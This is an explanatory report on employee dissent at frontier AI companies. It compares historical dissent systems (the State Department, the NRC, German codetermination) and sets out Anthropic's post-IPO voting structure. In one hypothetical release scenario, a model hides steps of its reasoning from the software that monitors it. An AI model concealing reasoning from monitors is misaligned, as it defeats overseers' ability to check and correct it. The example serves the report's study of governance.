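# Internal dissent and minority rights in AI companies: a check on leadership or a source of legitimacy

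## What would count as a check on leadership, and what as legitimation?

Internal dissent in AI companies is disagreement by employees or board members with their leaders' decisions about safety, speed or use. The companies discussed here are the few that build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, and a handful of rivals such as Meta and xAI. Every large firm has people who disagree with its leaders, but staff at AI companies may see a danger months before anyone outside can.

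By late 2026 the disagreement had extended to whether to release new models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some favoured keeping such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to strengthen security.

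An internal minority is a group of people who hold a recognised dissenting view on an important question but lack the power to decide it. They may well outnumber the executives they disagree with. Some companies now give such people official roles, access to documents and procedures for raising objections. These arrangements might act as a check, which is a power to stop, delay or change a decision leaders would otherwise have carried out. They might also amount to legitimation, which makes a decision more acceptable to staff or outsiders without changing it.

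### The people and the company around them

Safety researchers are the most visible dissenters. They test models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep control of them, so they often have the evidence that a dispute depends on. Other staff object to particular customers or uses. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Employees also organise, usually by open letter. More than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models. A few dissenters are directors chosen for their commitment to a mission. Unlike researchers, directors have a vote, and they are in a minority only when the other directors outvote them.

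The highest authority in an ordinary company is the board of directors, which shareholders elect. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. Everyone else answers to the chief executive, directly or through managers. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without showing good cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which aim at profit but also name a public purpose in their founding documents. The Delaware Code, which governs the many American companies registered in that state, requires the board of such a corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The Delaware Court of Chancery gave this duty some weight in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing deal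 at MPower Financing, a student lender. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, the courts expect them to seek the best price. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton's (2026) summary of the ruling, directors of a public benefit corporation who approve a change of control need not maximise value for shareholders, and instead "can and must" balance the three interests.

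The ruling frees directors who wish to put safety ahead of price, but it gives employees no way to compel them to do so. The legal form gives more discretion to whoever already controls the board. Under the same section of the Code, the public benefit rules create no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the judge also held that the shareholders who sued had not alleged enough to overcome a statutory safe harbour that protects directors' decisions.

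A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published set of rules on which risks require which safeguards. Dissenters can appeal to it, but the company writes it and can rewrite it unless some other body must approve amendments.

### What a company can grant short of power

A company that wants to take its critics seriously can give them standing, meaning a recognised right to be heard on a decision before it is final. It can give them information, such as test results, drafts and release dates. It can also give them a route to influence, such as a meeting with the chief executive, a seat on a committee, or a dissent channel for taking a concern past their own manager. These measures are valuable because leaders sometimes act badly out of ignorance, and a good argument that reaches them may be enough to change the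 decision. But an employee can have all three and still lose every dispute, because leaders keep the power to decide.

Sherry Arnstein drew the same line in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a study of American urban programmes that invited poor residents to take part in planning. She contrasted the "empty ritual of participation" with the power needed to affect an outcome. The bottom two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, count as power. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. Most of what AI companies offer their dissenters would sit on the middle rungs.

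Arnstein's ladder fits companies imperfectly. The residents she wrote about had a democratic claim to govern their own neighbourhoods, but a research scientist has no such claim over an employer. The scientist may also be wrong, so giving the minority more power, as the higher rungs do, does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Employees without formal power still have something to bargain with. In the standard account, given by the economist Albert Hirschman in 1970, people who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or try to repair it from within by complaint, argument or protest (voice). Exit is powerful, but managers can usually infer from a resignation only that something is wrong, and rarely what. Voice gives them far more information, but it takes time, invites reprisals and often requires people to act together, when each would rather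 somebody else took the risk. Loyalty, meaning members' attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives them a reason to speak.

A credible threat to leave gives employees' objections more weight, because managers risk losing staff if they don't listen. But actual departures can weaken internal dissent, since the first to leave are often the people who would have argued hardest. Hirschman observed that autocratic rulers have at times let their critics emigrate for this reason.

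Political scientists later turned the idea into a small game that shows what makes a threat to leave credible. Leaders gain 1 from going ahead with a disputed decision, and keeping the objector is worth *L* to them. The objector gets 0 from staying silently, *E* from leaving, and 1 from winning the argument, and speaking up reduces the objector's payoff by *c*. The leaders end up with 1 if they go ahead and the objector leaves, and with *L* if they give way. So they give way only when the objector would really leave (*E* is greater than 0) and is worth more to them than the decision (*L* is greater than 1). The threat therefore fails if the objector has nowhere else to work or is easy to replace. An objector with very good prospects elsewhere (*E* greater than 1 − *c*) does better to leave without speaking up, so the company never hears the argument.

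Elite AI researchers seem to meet both conditions unusually often. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, cited one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and put pay for standouts at $5 million or more a year. Curi reported that competition for talent had since pushed some packages into the hundreds of millions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin attributed part of the success of staff objections to companies' fear of losing people they need.

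However, staff can use this leverage to support a chief executive as well as to oppose one. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse and got the directors to reinstate him. Resignations also don't always weaken dissent among those who stay. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

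*Exit vs Voice*, a theoretical study of divestment and boycotts, gives a reason to favour staying. It concluded that in a competitive world, exit does less than voice to move firms towards responsible conduct. But it studied investors and consumers, and its conclusion may not apply to researchers. When an investor sells a share, another buyer can take it up, whereas a company may be unable to replace a researcher who knows how its largest training runs work.

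### Four tests

An arrangement's name reveals little about what it can do. Four questions get closer:

1. Blocking: can the minority stop or delay a decision without the leaders' consent?
2. Information: does it see the relevant information in time?
3. Security: can leaders remove it or rewrite its mandate?
4. Cost: has a decision changed at a cost to the leaders?

The Brookings commentary was enthusiastic about the power of AI staff but acknowledged that there may be no employee who can single-handedly stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets that training requires. It suggested that employees press for an elected representative on the board or for a works council, a formal body through which staff advise executives. An advisory council would improve employees' standing and access to information but would still fail the blocking test. Delay counts as blocking because it gives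 time for more testing, or for a board to take an interest.

To serve as a check, information has to arrive while the decision is still open. In late 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill on AI that would have restricted state AI laws. Wiblin complained that the company had promoted it privately, which made it very hard for people inside or outside the company to object. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and called it a failure of communication, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state law. The objections seem to have had some effect, but they came after the company had begun promoting the draft.

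A power to block does little without protection from dismissal, since leaders who cannot overrule a group can replace its members. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its security depends on; Wiblin thought the reasons the three say they were given looked like pretexts. Whichever account is right, the company could remove them and decide how to explain it. Protection could mean requiring someone other than the executives to approve a dismissal, without guaranteeing anyone a job for life.

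The cost test is based on what leaders have done, rather than on the rules as the other tests are. When leaders accept advice that suits them, that doesn't show the adviser has any power, so the best evidence comes from cases in which they gave up money, time or an ambition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Curi presented this as a sign of the researchers' influence. It is weaker evidence that they could influence a release or a training run, where a company has far more than $25 million at stake.

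### One release, told twice

A hypothetical case illustrates the tests. A company plans to release a model on 1 March, a week before a rival's launch. Its eight-person safety group finds that the model sometimes hides steps of its reasoning from the software that monitors it. The group writes a memo to request a postponement.

In one version, the company's charter bars any release until the safety group signs off, and executives cannot amend the charter alone. Only the board can override a refusal, and it must do so by a vote and give written reasons. The group has had the test logs since training began, and the chief executive cannot dismiss its head without the board's approval. He asks the board to override the group's refusal, and the board declines. Engineers need seven weeks to fix the fault and repeat the tests. The rival launches first and wins a large customer.

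In the other version, the same eight people write the same memo, but they received the logs only nine days before the launch. The chief executive gives them two hours, asks good questions and thanks them warmly. The company releases the model on 1 March. A published safety report says the company weighed dissenting views before the release, and in May the company moves the group into the product division under a new manager.

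The hearing in the second version may have been more courteous than in the first, and the chief executive may have been sincere. The eight may even have left feeling better about the decision, since experiments on voice suggest that a hearing can make people more willing to accept an outcome it did not change. Even if everyone acts in good faith, such treatment can over time become co-optation, in which an organisation reduces its critics' opposition by absorbing them.

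### Why the two are hard to tell apart

The charter in the first version would also give the company legitimacy. Customers, regulators and new recruits have better grounds to trust a company whose safety group can halt a launch, and the company has good reason to advertise that power. This legitimacy is based on a real check. But the company could also cite the group's power over releases to reassure people about decisions the charter doesn't cover, such as military contracts or internal uses of a model. The charter would then help legitimise those decisions without constraining them.

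A company's motive for adopting a policy also doesn't settle whether the policy checks leadership or legitimizes it. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after a public dispute over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. Perhaps much of it was. But a company that adopts a rule to protect its reputation may later find the rule awkward to break, and a sincere company may write a rule that doesn't bind anyone.

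Outcomes can also mislead us about whether dissent checked leadership. Suppose that in the first version the engineers trace the hidden steps to a logging error, the group withdraws its objection, and the model is released on 1 March. An outsider would see an objection followed by a release on schedule, exactly as in the second version. Or suppose that the chief executive, expecting a refusal, had postponed the launch in January before anyone wrote a memo. The veto would then have delayed the launch without anyone using it, and an outsider would see no sign of its effect. An unchanged decision therefore does not prove that leaders ignored dissent. It is more useful to ask whether the group could have refused, and whether it dropped its objection freely.

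A changed decision is also ambiguous evidence that dissent acted as a check. In 2026 OpenAI moved from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push the company towards this position. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the technology and how quickly its capabilities are advancing ultimately drive the company's positions. People close to the companies also pointed to a growing political backlash, which had persuaded executives that some regulation was coming and that it was better to help shape it. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed without the company's internal record.

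## When has recognised dissent changed decisions in other institutions?

AI companies keep most of their internal records private, so the best evidence on what recognised dissent can do comes from elsewhere. Psychologists can run the same decision with and without a dissenter and count how often the result changes. Some governments and companies have given dissenters formal rights for decades, long enough for historians and economists to study how those rights have worked.

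### Dissent in the laboratory

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues asked groups of six people to name the colour of a series of blue slides. Two members of each experimental group were secretly working for the experimenters and called some or all of the slides green. Green answers were significantly more common than in groups without such a pair when the two said green every time, but the pair had very little effect when they wavered. According to *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, a summary for students, 172 people took part and each group saw 36 slides. With a consistent pair, 8.42% of answers were green, against 1.25% with a pair who said green 24 times and blue 12 times.

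That is about one answer in twelve. The pair was more persuasive when it was consistent, even though its answer was wrong. A colour discrimination test suggested that people's private perception had shifted too, and Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) later claimed that a minority could change the afterimage people saw once a slide had gone. Other psychologists failed to reproduce this. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* found shifts whether the odd answer came from a minority or a majority, which suggests that people were simply looking harder at the slides.

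Charlan Nemeth, another psychologist, tested whether it matters that a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In the versions with dissent, the third wanted a high one. This person's arguments were word for word the same whether participants believed the dissent was sincere or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

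Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent did more to make people reconsider the question. A follow-up experiment, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, also favoured the sincere dissenter. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth said that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is hard to have a real argument with somebody who is pretending. Reviews of the research have still found that groups with an assigned critic make better decisions than groups with none. But somebody appointed to attack a company's release plan is unlikely to have the same effect as a colleague who thinks the plan is dangerous.

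Nemeth's participants were thinking alone, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied group decisions. Groups of three students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. Candidate C was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, against four good and six bad for each rival. The experimenters split this information among the members, so that each saw all of the rivals' good points but only two of each rival's bad ones, and all of C's bad points but only three of C's good ones. Most people therefore began with the wrong favourite, and a group could find out that C was best only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups are known to be bad at solving such problems.

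All 19 groups that had the full information chose the right candidate, C. Among groups whose members began by agreeing on a wrong candidate, 2 of 28 (7%) chose C. When members disagreed at the start but all of them were wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When one of the dissenting views favoured C, 26 of 42 (62%) did. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available information, against 54%. One of the groups that began in agreement mentioned no facts about any candidate.

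So dissent can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes people share their information. But three-quarters of the groups with only mistaken dissenters still chose badly, and their advantage over the unanimous groups was barely statistically significant. An earlier experiment, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, had found no benefit from disagreement.

The pilot experiment also required a unanimous choice, so one stubborn member could hold up the decision, which most employees cannot do. The three members had equal rank, and all stood to gain from the right answer. In a company, the chief executive can end the discussion, and people may agree on every test result but still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Pooling information will not settle that disagreement.

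### Why a hearing can feel fair when it changes nothing

Other experiments support the view that dissent procedures legitimise decisions. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported a study of 179 undergraduates who worked on a task towards a target set by the experimenter. Some students gave no opinion on the target, some gave their opinion before the experimenter settled it, and others gave theirs only after being told the target was final. Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

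People may not need to speak to consider a process fair. *Action or opportunity*, a thesis experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the process was, but actually speaking did not. According to Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, justifying a decision can also make people judge the procedure as fairer, whether or not they had a say in the decision.

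A company could therefore make its staff feel better about a release by inviting comments after it had already fixed the date, and by explaining its decision well. This is a reason to distrust staff surveys as evidence of a check on leadership. Employees' reports that leaders heard them out are some evidence of how leaders treat people, but very little evidence of who can change a decision. Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, concluded from a wide review of this research that fair procedures improve people's attitudes towards authorities and institutions more than their satisfaction with the outcome. A hearing may thus protect a chief executive's standing even among researchers who still think the decision was wrong.

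But the students who could still influence the target gave the higher ratings, so people do seem to care about having an effect. The experiments do not show that every hearing is a sham, or that leaders who hold hearings are cynical. The students also had little at stake and met the experimenter only once. A researcher who thinks a model could kill people, and whose objections have failed on five successive releases, may get less comfort from being heard a sixth time. Work by the psychologist Robert Folger in the 1970s found that letting people speak can backfire in some conditions, when they see no improvement and come to think the procedure is rigged.

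### What happens to critics who are brought inside

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the standard account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate power and improve farming in a very poor region. Local interests might have fought it as an intrusion from Washington. The TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions and entrusted much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, the lobby for better-off farmers.

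Selznick distinguished two ways of bringing outsiders in. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the outward signs of authority and some administrative work with people who get no real power over policy. He put the TVA's many local farmers' associations in this class. In informal co-optation, leaders quietly give real influence to a group strong enough to make trouble for them. The agricultural colleges got this kind of influence. Their allies inside the TVA came to dominate its farm policy, persuaded it to keep less of the land around its reservoirs in public ownership, and drew it into conflict with other federal agencies that were trying to conserve soil or help poor tenants.

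Co-optation can thus change the organisation as well as its critics. How much a group changed the TVA depended on the power it already had. The colleges had allies in Congress and agents in every county, whom the TVA could not easily replace, while the ordinary farmers on its committees had nothing comparable. Researchers whom an AI company would struggle to replace are in a similar position to the colleges, and an advisory panel with no leverage of its own is more like the farmers. The colleges' influence was not obviously good for the public, however, because they used it for the farmers they already served.

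James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and the White House until 1966, described how the Johnson administration "domesticated" officials who doubted the Vietnam War. In his account, "How Could Vietnam Happen?" (*The Atlantic*, April 1968), their criticism lost its force even though nobody silenced them. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, opposed escalation from the start. His colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and regularly invited him to state his case. Thomson wrote that this allowed Ball to feel he had fought for what was right and the others to feel they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson would greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

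In July 1965 Ball argued at length, in front of President Johnson, against sending more troops to Vietnam. A week later Johnson announced he would raise American forces there from 75,000 to 125,000. Ball wrote in his memoirs that he was never playing a part, and that Johnson called him the "devil's advocate" so that the administration would have an explanation if outsiders learned that a senior official opposed its policy. If Nemeth is right, the label would also have weakened Ball's arguments inside the room, because his colleagues could discount them as a performance.

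Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". Officials kept quiet on one issue to keep their influence for the next, and they put off resigning because they thought they could do more good from within. Each silence was reasonable on its own, but they might never find the occasion to use the influence they had saved. Anyone who joins an AI company to make it safer faces the same hazard.

Thomson was a critic of the war writing about people he knew, and he could not show that Johnson would have acted differently if Ball had resigned in public. Some of the doubters may simply have lost the argument. But the episode shows that a dissenter can have rank, secret information and access to the president without changing the main decision.

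### Three formal systems

The US State Department created one of the best-known official dissent procedures, partly because of the Vietnam War. The US nuclear regulator created another for technical disputes about safety. German law goes further by giving employees votes on company boards and allowing their elected works councils to withhold consent on some matters.

| System | Who can object or vote | Who decides | Can dissenters hold up the decision? |
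|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Any American employee of the department | The Secretary of State and senior officials | No |
| Differing Professional Opinions, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Any employee of the commission | A senior manager, after a panel reports | No |
| German supervisory boards | Employee directors, with a third or half of the seats | The whole board | Seldom, because shareholders' directors can usually outvote them |
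| German works councils | A council that employees elect | Employer and council together, or a conciliation board | Yes, on matters listed in law |

#### The Dissent Channel

Berndt and Holzer relate in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that more than 50 diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia in November 1970. The letter leaked, and President Nixon rang a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire them all. The signatories kept their jobs. Three months later the department gave officers a right to submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty", and in 1972 it created the Dissent Channel.

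State Department staff had to press for answers to their dissent as well as for a way to send it. The department's first instructions, in late 1971, didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. The head of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected, and the 1972 version made the Secretary's policy planning staff responsible for handling messages. In a 1998 version of the rules, *Dissent Channel*, the department promised "serious, high-level review and response". The planning staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to give a substantive reply, according to *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Supervisors, including ambassadors, cannot stop or alter a message, as The Foreign Service Journal (2011) noted, and the inspector general can investigate abuse of the process. But these rules don't require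 the department to wait for the reply before it acts.

Diplomats have used the channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Many concerned fairly specific policies. For example, Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) describes a cable from an officer in Geneva who thought that opposing every new item of United Nations spending was often counter-productive. Most disagreement at the department takes place in ordinary memos and meetings, so the small number of messages does not mean that diplomats rarely object.

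The effects of the messages are harder to establish. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, sent what many people regard as the first one. In it, his staff urged the administration to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The message won support inside the department but did not change the policy. Berndt and Holzer say that later messages have led officials to review policies, adapt them or change their timing, and that some dissents influenced leaders years later. Both know the subject well, since Holzer used to oversee the channel and Berndt is a historian at the department, but they are writing about their own employer. The recent messages they credit with results are still classified, so outsiders can't check the claim.

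The channel has also served the department's image. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the Nixon administration tried to improve its own reputation by presenting the channel to the public as a way to give rank-and-file diplomats more influence. In 2021 Secretary Antony Blinken told senators that he placed "tremendous value" on it and had factored what he read there into his thinking and actions. That July, embassy staff in Kabul had used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could fall quickly once American troops left, and the government fell in August.

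In 2025, a group of officers used the channel to send a message opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credited the message with starting discussions inside the government and prompting inquiries in Congress, but the administration still dismantled the agency. Eric Burkett, one of the signatories, was proud of having taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. The Journal also reported that the diplomats' professional association later gave ten of the officers an award for constructive dissent.

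The channel's protections have also weakened. The department added a rating for "fidelity" to its staff evaluations. In AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a survey by the same association, 77% of respondents called this a major or moderate concern. Among respondents reconsidering their careers, 41% mentioned fear of being personally targeted. The association is a union in open conflict with the administration, and only its members took part, so the figures may overstate concern across the whole service. Axios' *Dangerously low* (2025) quoted the department's reply that Secretary Marco Rubio "values candid insights from patriotic Americans". AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* relayed a New York Times report that training for new staff no longer mentions the channel. Leaders can evidently make a dissent procedure much less useful without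 repealing it.

#### Differing Professional Opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American civil reactors, has run its Differing Professional Opinions programme since 1980. An employee who disagrees with an established position on a technical, legal or policy question can file a written opinion. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of knowledgeable staff who did not work on the disputed decision, and the employee may suggest one of its members. The panel reports to the manager, who must decide the case and give reasons. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency and can ask it to publish the file. Under a separate non-concurrence procedure, staff can decline to endorse a document while colleagues are still drafting it. Managers must answer the objection in writing, but they can still issue the document.

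In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a dissenting opinion. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the reactors should not run until the owner had shown they were safe. An agency panel disagreed with him, his appeal failed in 2014, and the plant kept running throughout. Outsiders can at least read in the file what Peck claimed and why the agency rejected it.

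In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to new rules that let plants keep using steam generators with certain cracks in their tubes. After years of argument, the agency referred the dispute to its independent advisory committee on reactor safety. In 2001 the committee concluded that the rules could stand but that several of Hopenfeld's points had merit, and the agency added those points to its research programme.

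The panel is the most useful part of this design because someone other than the original decision-maker examines the facts. Its members still work for the agency, though, and a manager makes the final decision. The agency forbids retaliation, but some employees who used these procedures have told its reviewers that doing so damaged their careers.

#### German codetermination

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Employee representatives hold a third of the supervisory board's seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. They hold half in larger companies, but the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote to break a tie. This system is called codetermination. Managers cannot withdraw employees' right to take part in governing the company because it is set down in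 law.

A 1994 reform in Germany gave economists an unusually good way to measure the effect of these seats. Until August of that year, even small stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The reform exempted newly founded corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for most existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded shortly before the cut-off with those founded shortly after. The two groups should have been similar apart from the seats, so the reform is a quasi-experiment that comes close to a randomised trial. The paper also checks its results against limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

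They found no effect on wages, even in companies with the most freedom to set pay, and workers did not receive a larger share of what the company earned. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, more fixed capital, although critics of codetermination had predicted that investors would hold back for fear that workers would seize the returns. In a later review of the wider evidence with Shakked Noy, Jäger and Schoefer suggested that board seats tend to have small effects because the law gives worker representatives little real power. Employee directors with a third of the votes lose every contested vote if the shareholders' directors vote together. The original study measured only pay and investment, so it could not show whether a board had reconsidered a hazardous product after an employee director questioned it.

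Works councils, which employees elect at the workplace, have more power over a narrower range of subjects. An employer cannot introduce software to monitor staff, for example, without the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A dismissal is void if the employer did not consult the council first, and the employer needs the consent of the council or a court to sack a council member. The council has rights to information and consultation on which products the company makes and when they go on sale, but it has no veto.

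Workers' board seats carry more weight than usual at Volkswagen, because a special law requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve opening or relocating a plant. In 2024 managers said they might close factories in Germany for the first time. That December, after long negotiations, they agreed to drop immediate closures, and the union accepted pay restraint and more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030. The managers' concession was expensive, but the board seats were only part of the reason for it. The workers had also gone on strike, and the state of Lower Saxony, a major shareholder, opposed closures too.

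Employees also held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while its engineers were fitting cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Directors cannot vote against something that nobody brings to the board. And employee directors answer to a workforce whose jobs depend on selling cars, so they would not necessarily have been the first to object.

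### Which features went with changed decisions

Only the German board study has a proper comparison group, and it measured effects on companies rather than whether particular objections changed decisions. The cases are too few to do more than suggest a pattern, but in these cases leaders conceded most when they could not proceed without the dissenters' agreement, as with the works councils and Volkswagen's factories. Access to senior leaders had much less effect, as with Ball, who could speak to the president in person, and the Dissent Channel, whose messages are addressed to the Secretary of State.

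The subject of the dispute mattered too. Hopenfeld made claims about cracked tubes that other engineers could examine, and his agency had no major ambition that depended on the answer. The officers who wrote about Dhaka and USAID were challenging what their president most wanted to do. By Berndt and Holzer's account, dissent at the State Department has more often affected the timing of a policy or the way officials carried it out than the policy itself. Similarly, a complaint about a flawed test at an AI company would probably have more effect than an objection to training the next model at all.

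The NRC's staff are the closest match to AI safety researchers, since both are technical experts arguing about rare, severe accidents. But the NRC regulates an industry and sells nothing, so it loses no customers when a dissenter is right. Congress also oversees it, and the public can demand many of its documents. The State Department resembles an AI company in its secrecy and the personal authority of its leaders, but most career diplomats have job protections that at-will employees in the US lack. The German companies face the same commercial pressure as AI companies. But their employee directors and works councils exist mainly to protect jobs and working conditions, while AI dissenters often speak for people outside the company.

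AI companies also work much faster. The State Department has up to 60 working days to answer a dissent, and Hopenfeld waited almost a decade for his partial success. Steam generators stay in service for decades, so a late answer was still of some use. An AI company may release a model and begin training its successor before a panel on either timetable finishes its report.

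## Who inside an AI company can overrule its chief executive?

The directors can overrule a chief executive, as can those who choose the directors and those who can change the rules for choosing them. Outsiders know more about these people at Anthropic than at its rivals, because a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose who controls it. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) put its value at roughly $1.5 trillion and reported that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

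### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separates the right to share in its profits from the right to vote. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
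| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original October filing, describes the same powers. The amendment changed only when Class E is created, from the completion of the offering to just before it.

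The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC. The LLC's members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and five other co-founders. The share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 held by Class A shareholders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that its voting weight adjusts whenever the company issues more Class A stock, so new investors cannot dilute it. The founders had no extra votes of this kind before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

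The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for them that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and other awards, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that they would keep the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%.

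Dario Amodei does not control the founders' share alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can normally decide (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the decision generally falls to ordinary investors, because the founders' share is then split in the same proportion as the votes of Class A holders. For example, if those holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the founders' share also divides 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

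Founder control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later without paying for it. Ordinary investors would then elect the directors whom the trust does not, but they would gain power slowly. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, said the board would at that point divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, a structure companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

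### Who sits on the trust, and what they know

When Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026, though one of those four seats requires additional approval. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Two of them are Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic had not yet named the third when Wang, Kerber and Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, described the plan in September.

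The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. Before an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This gives management a chance to argue against a candidate, but not to veto one. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

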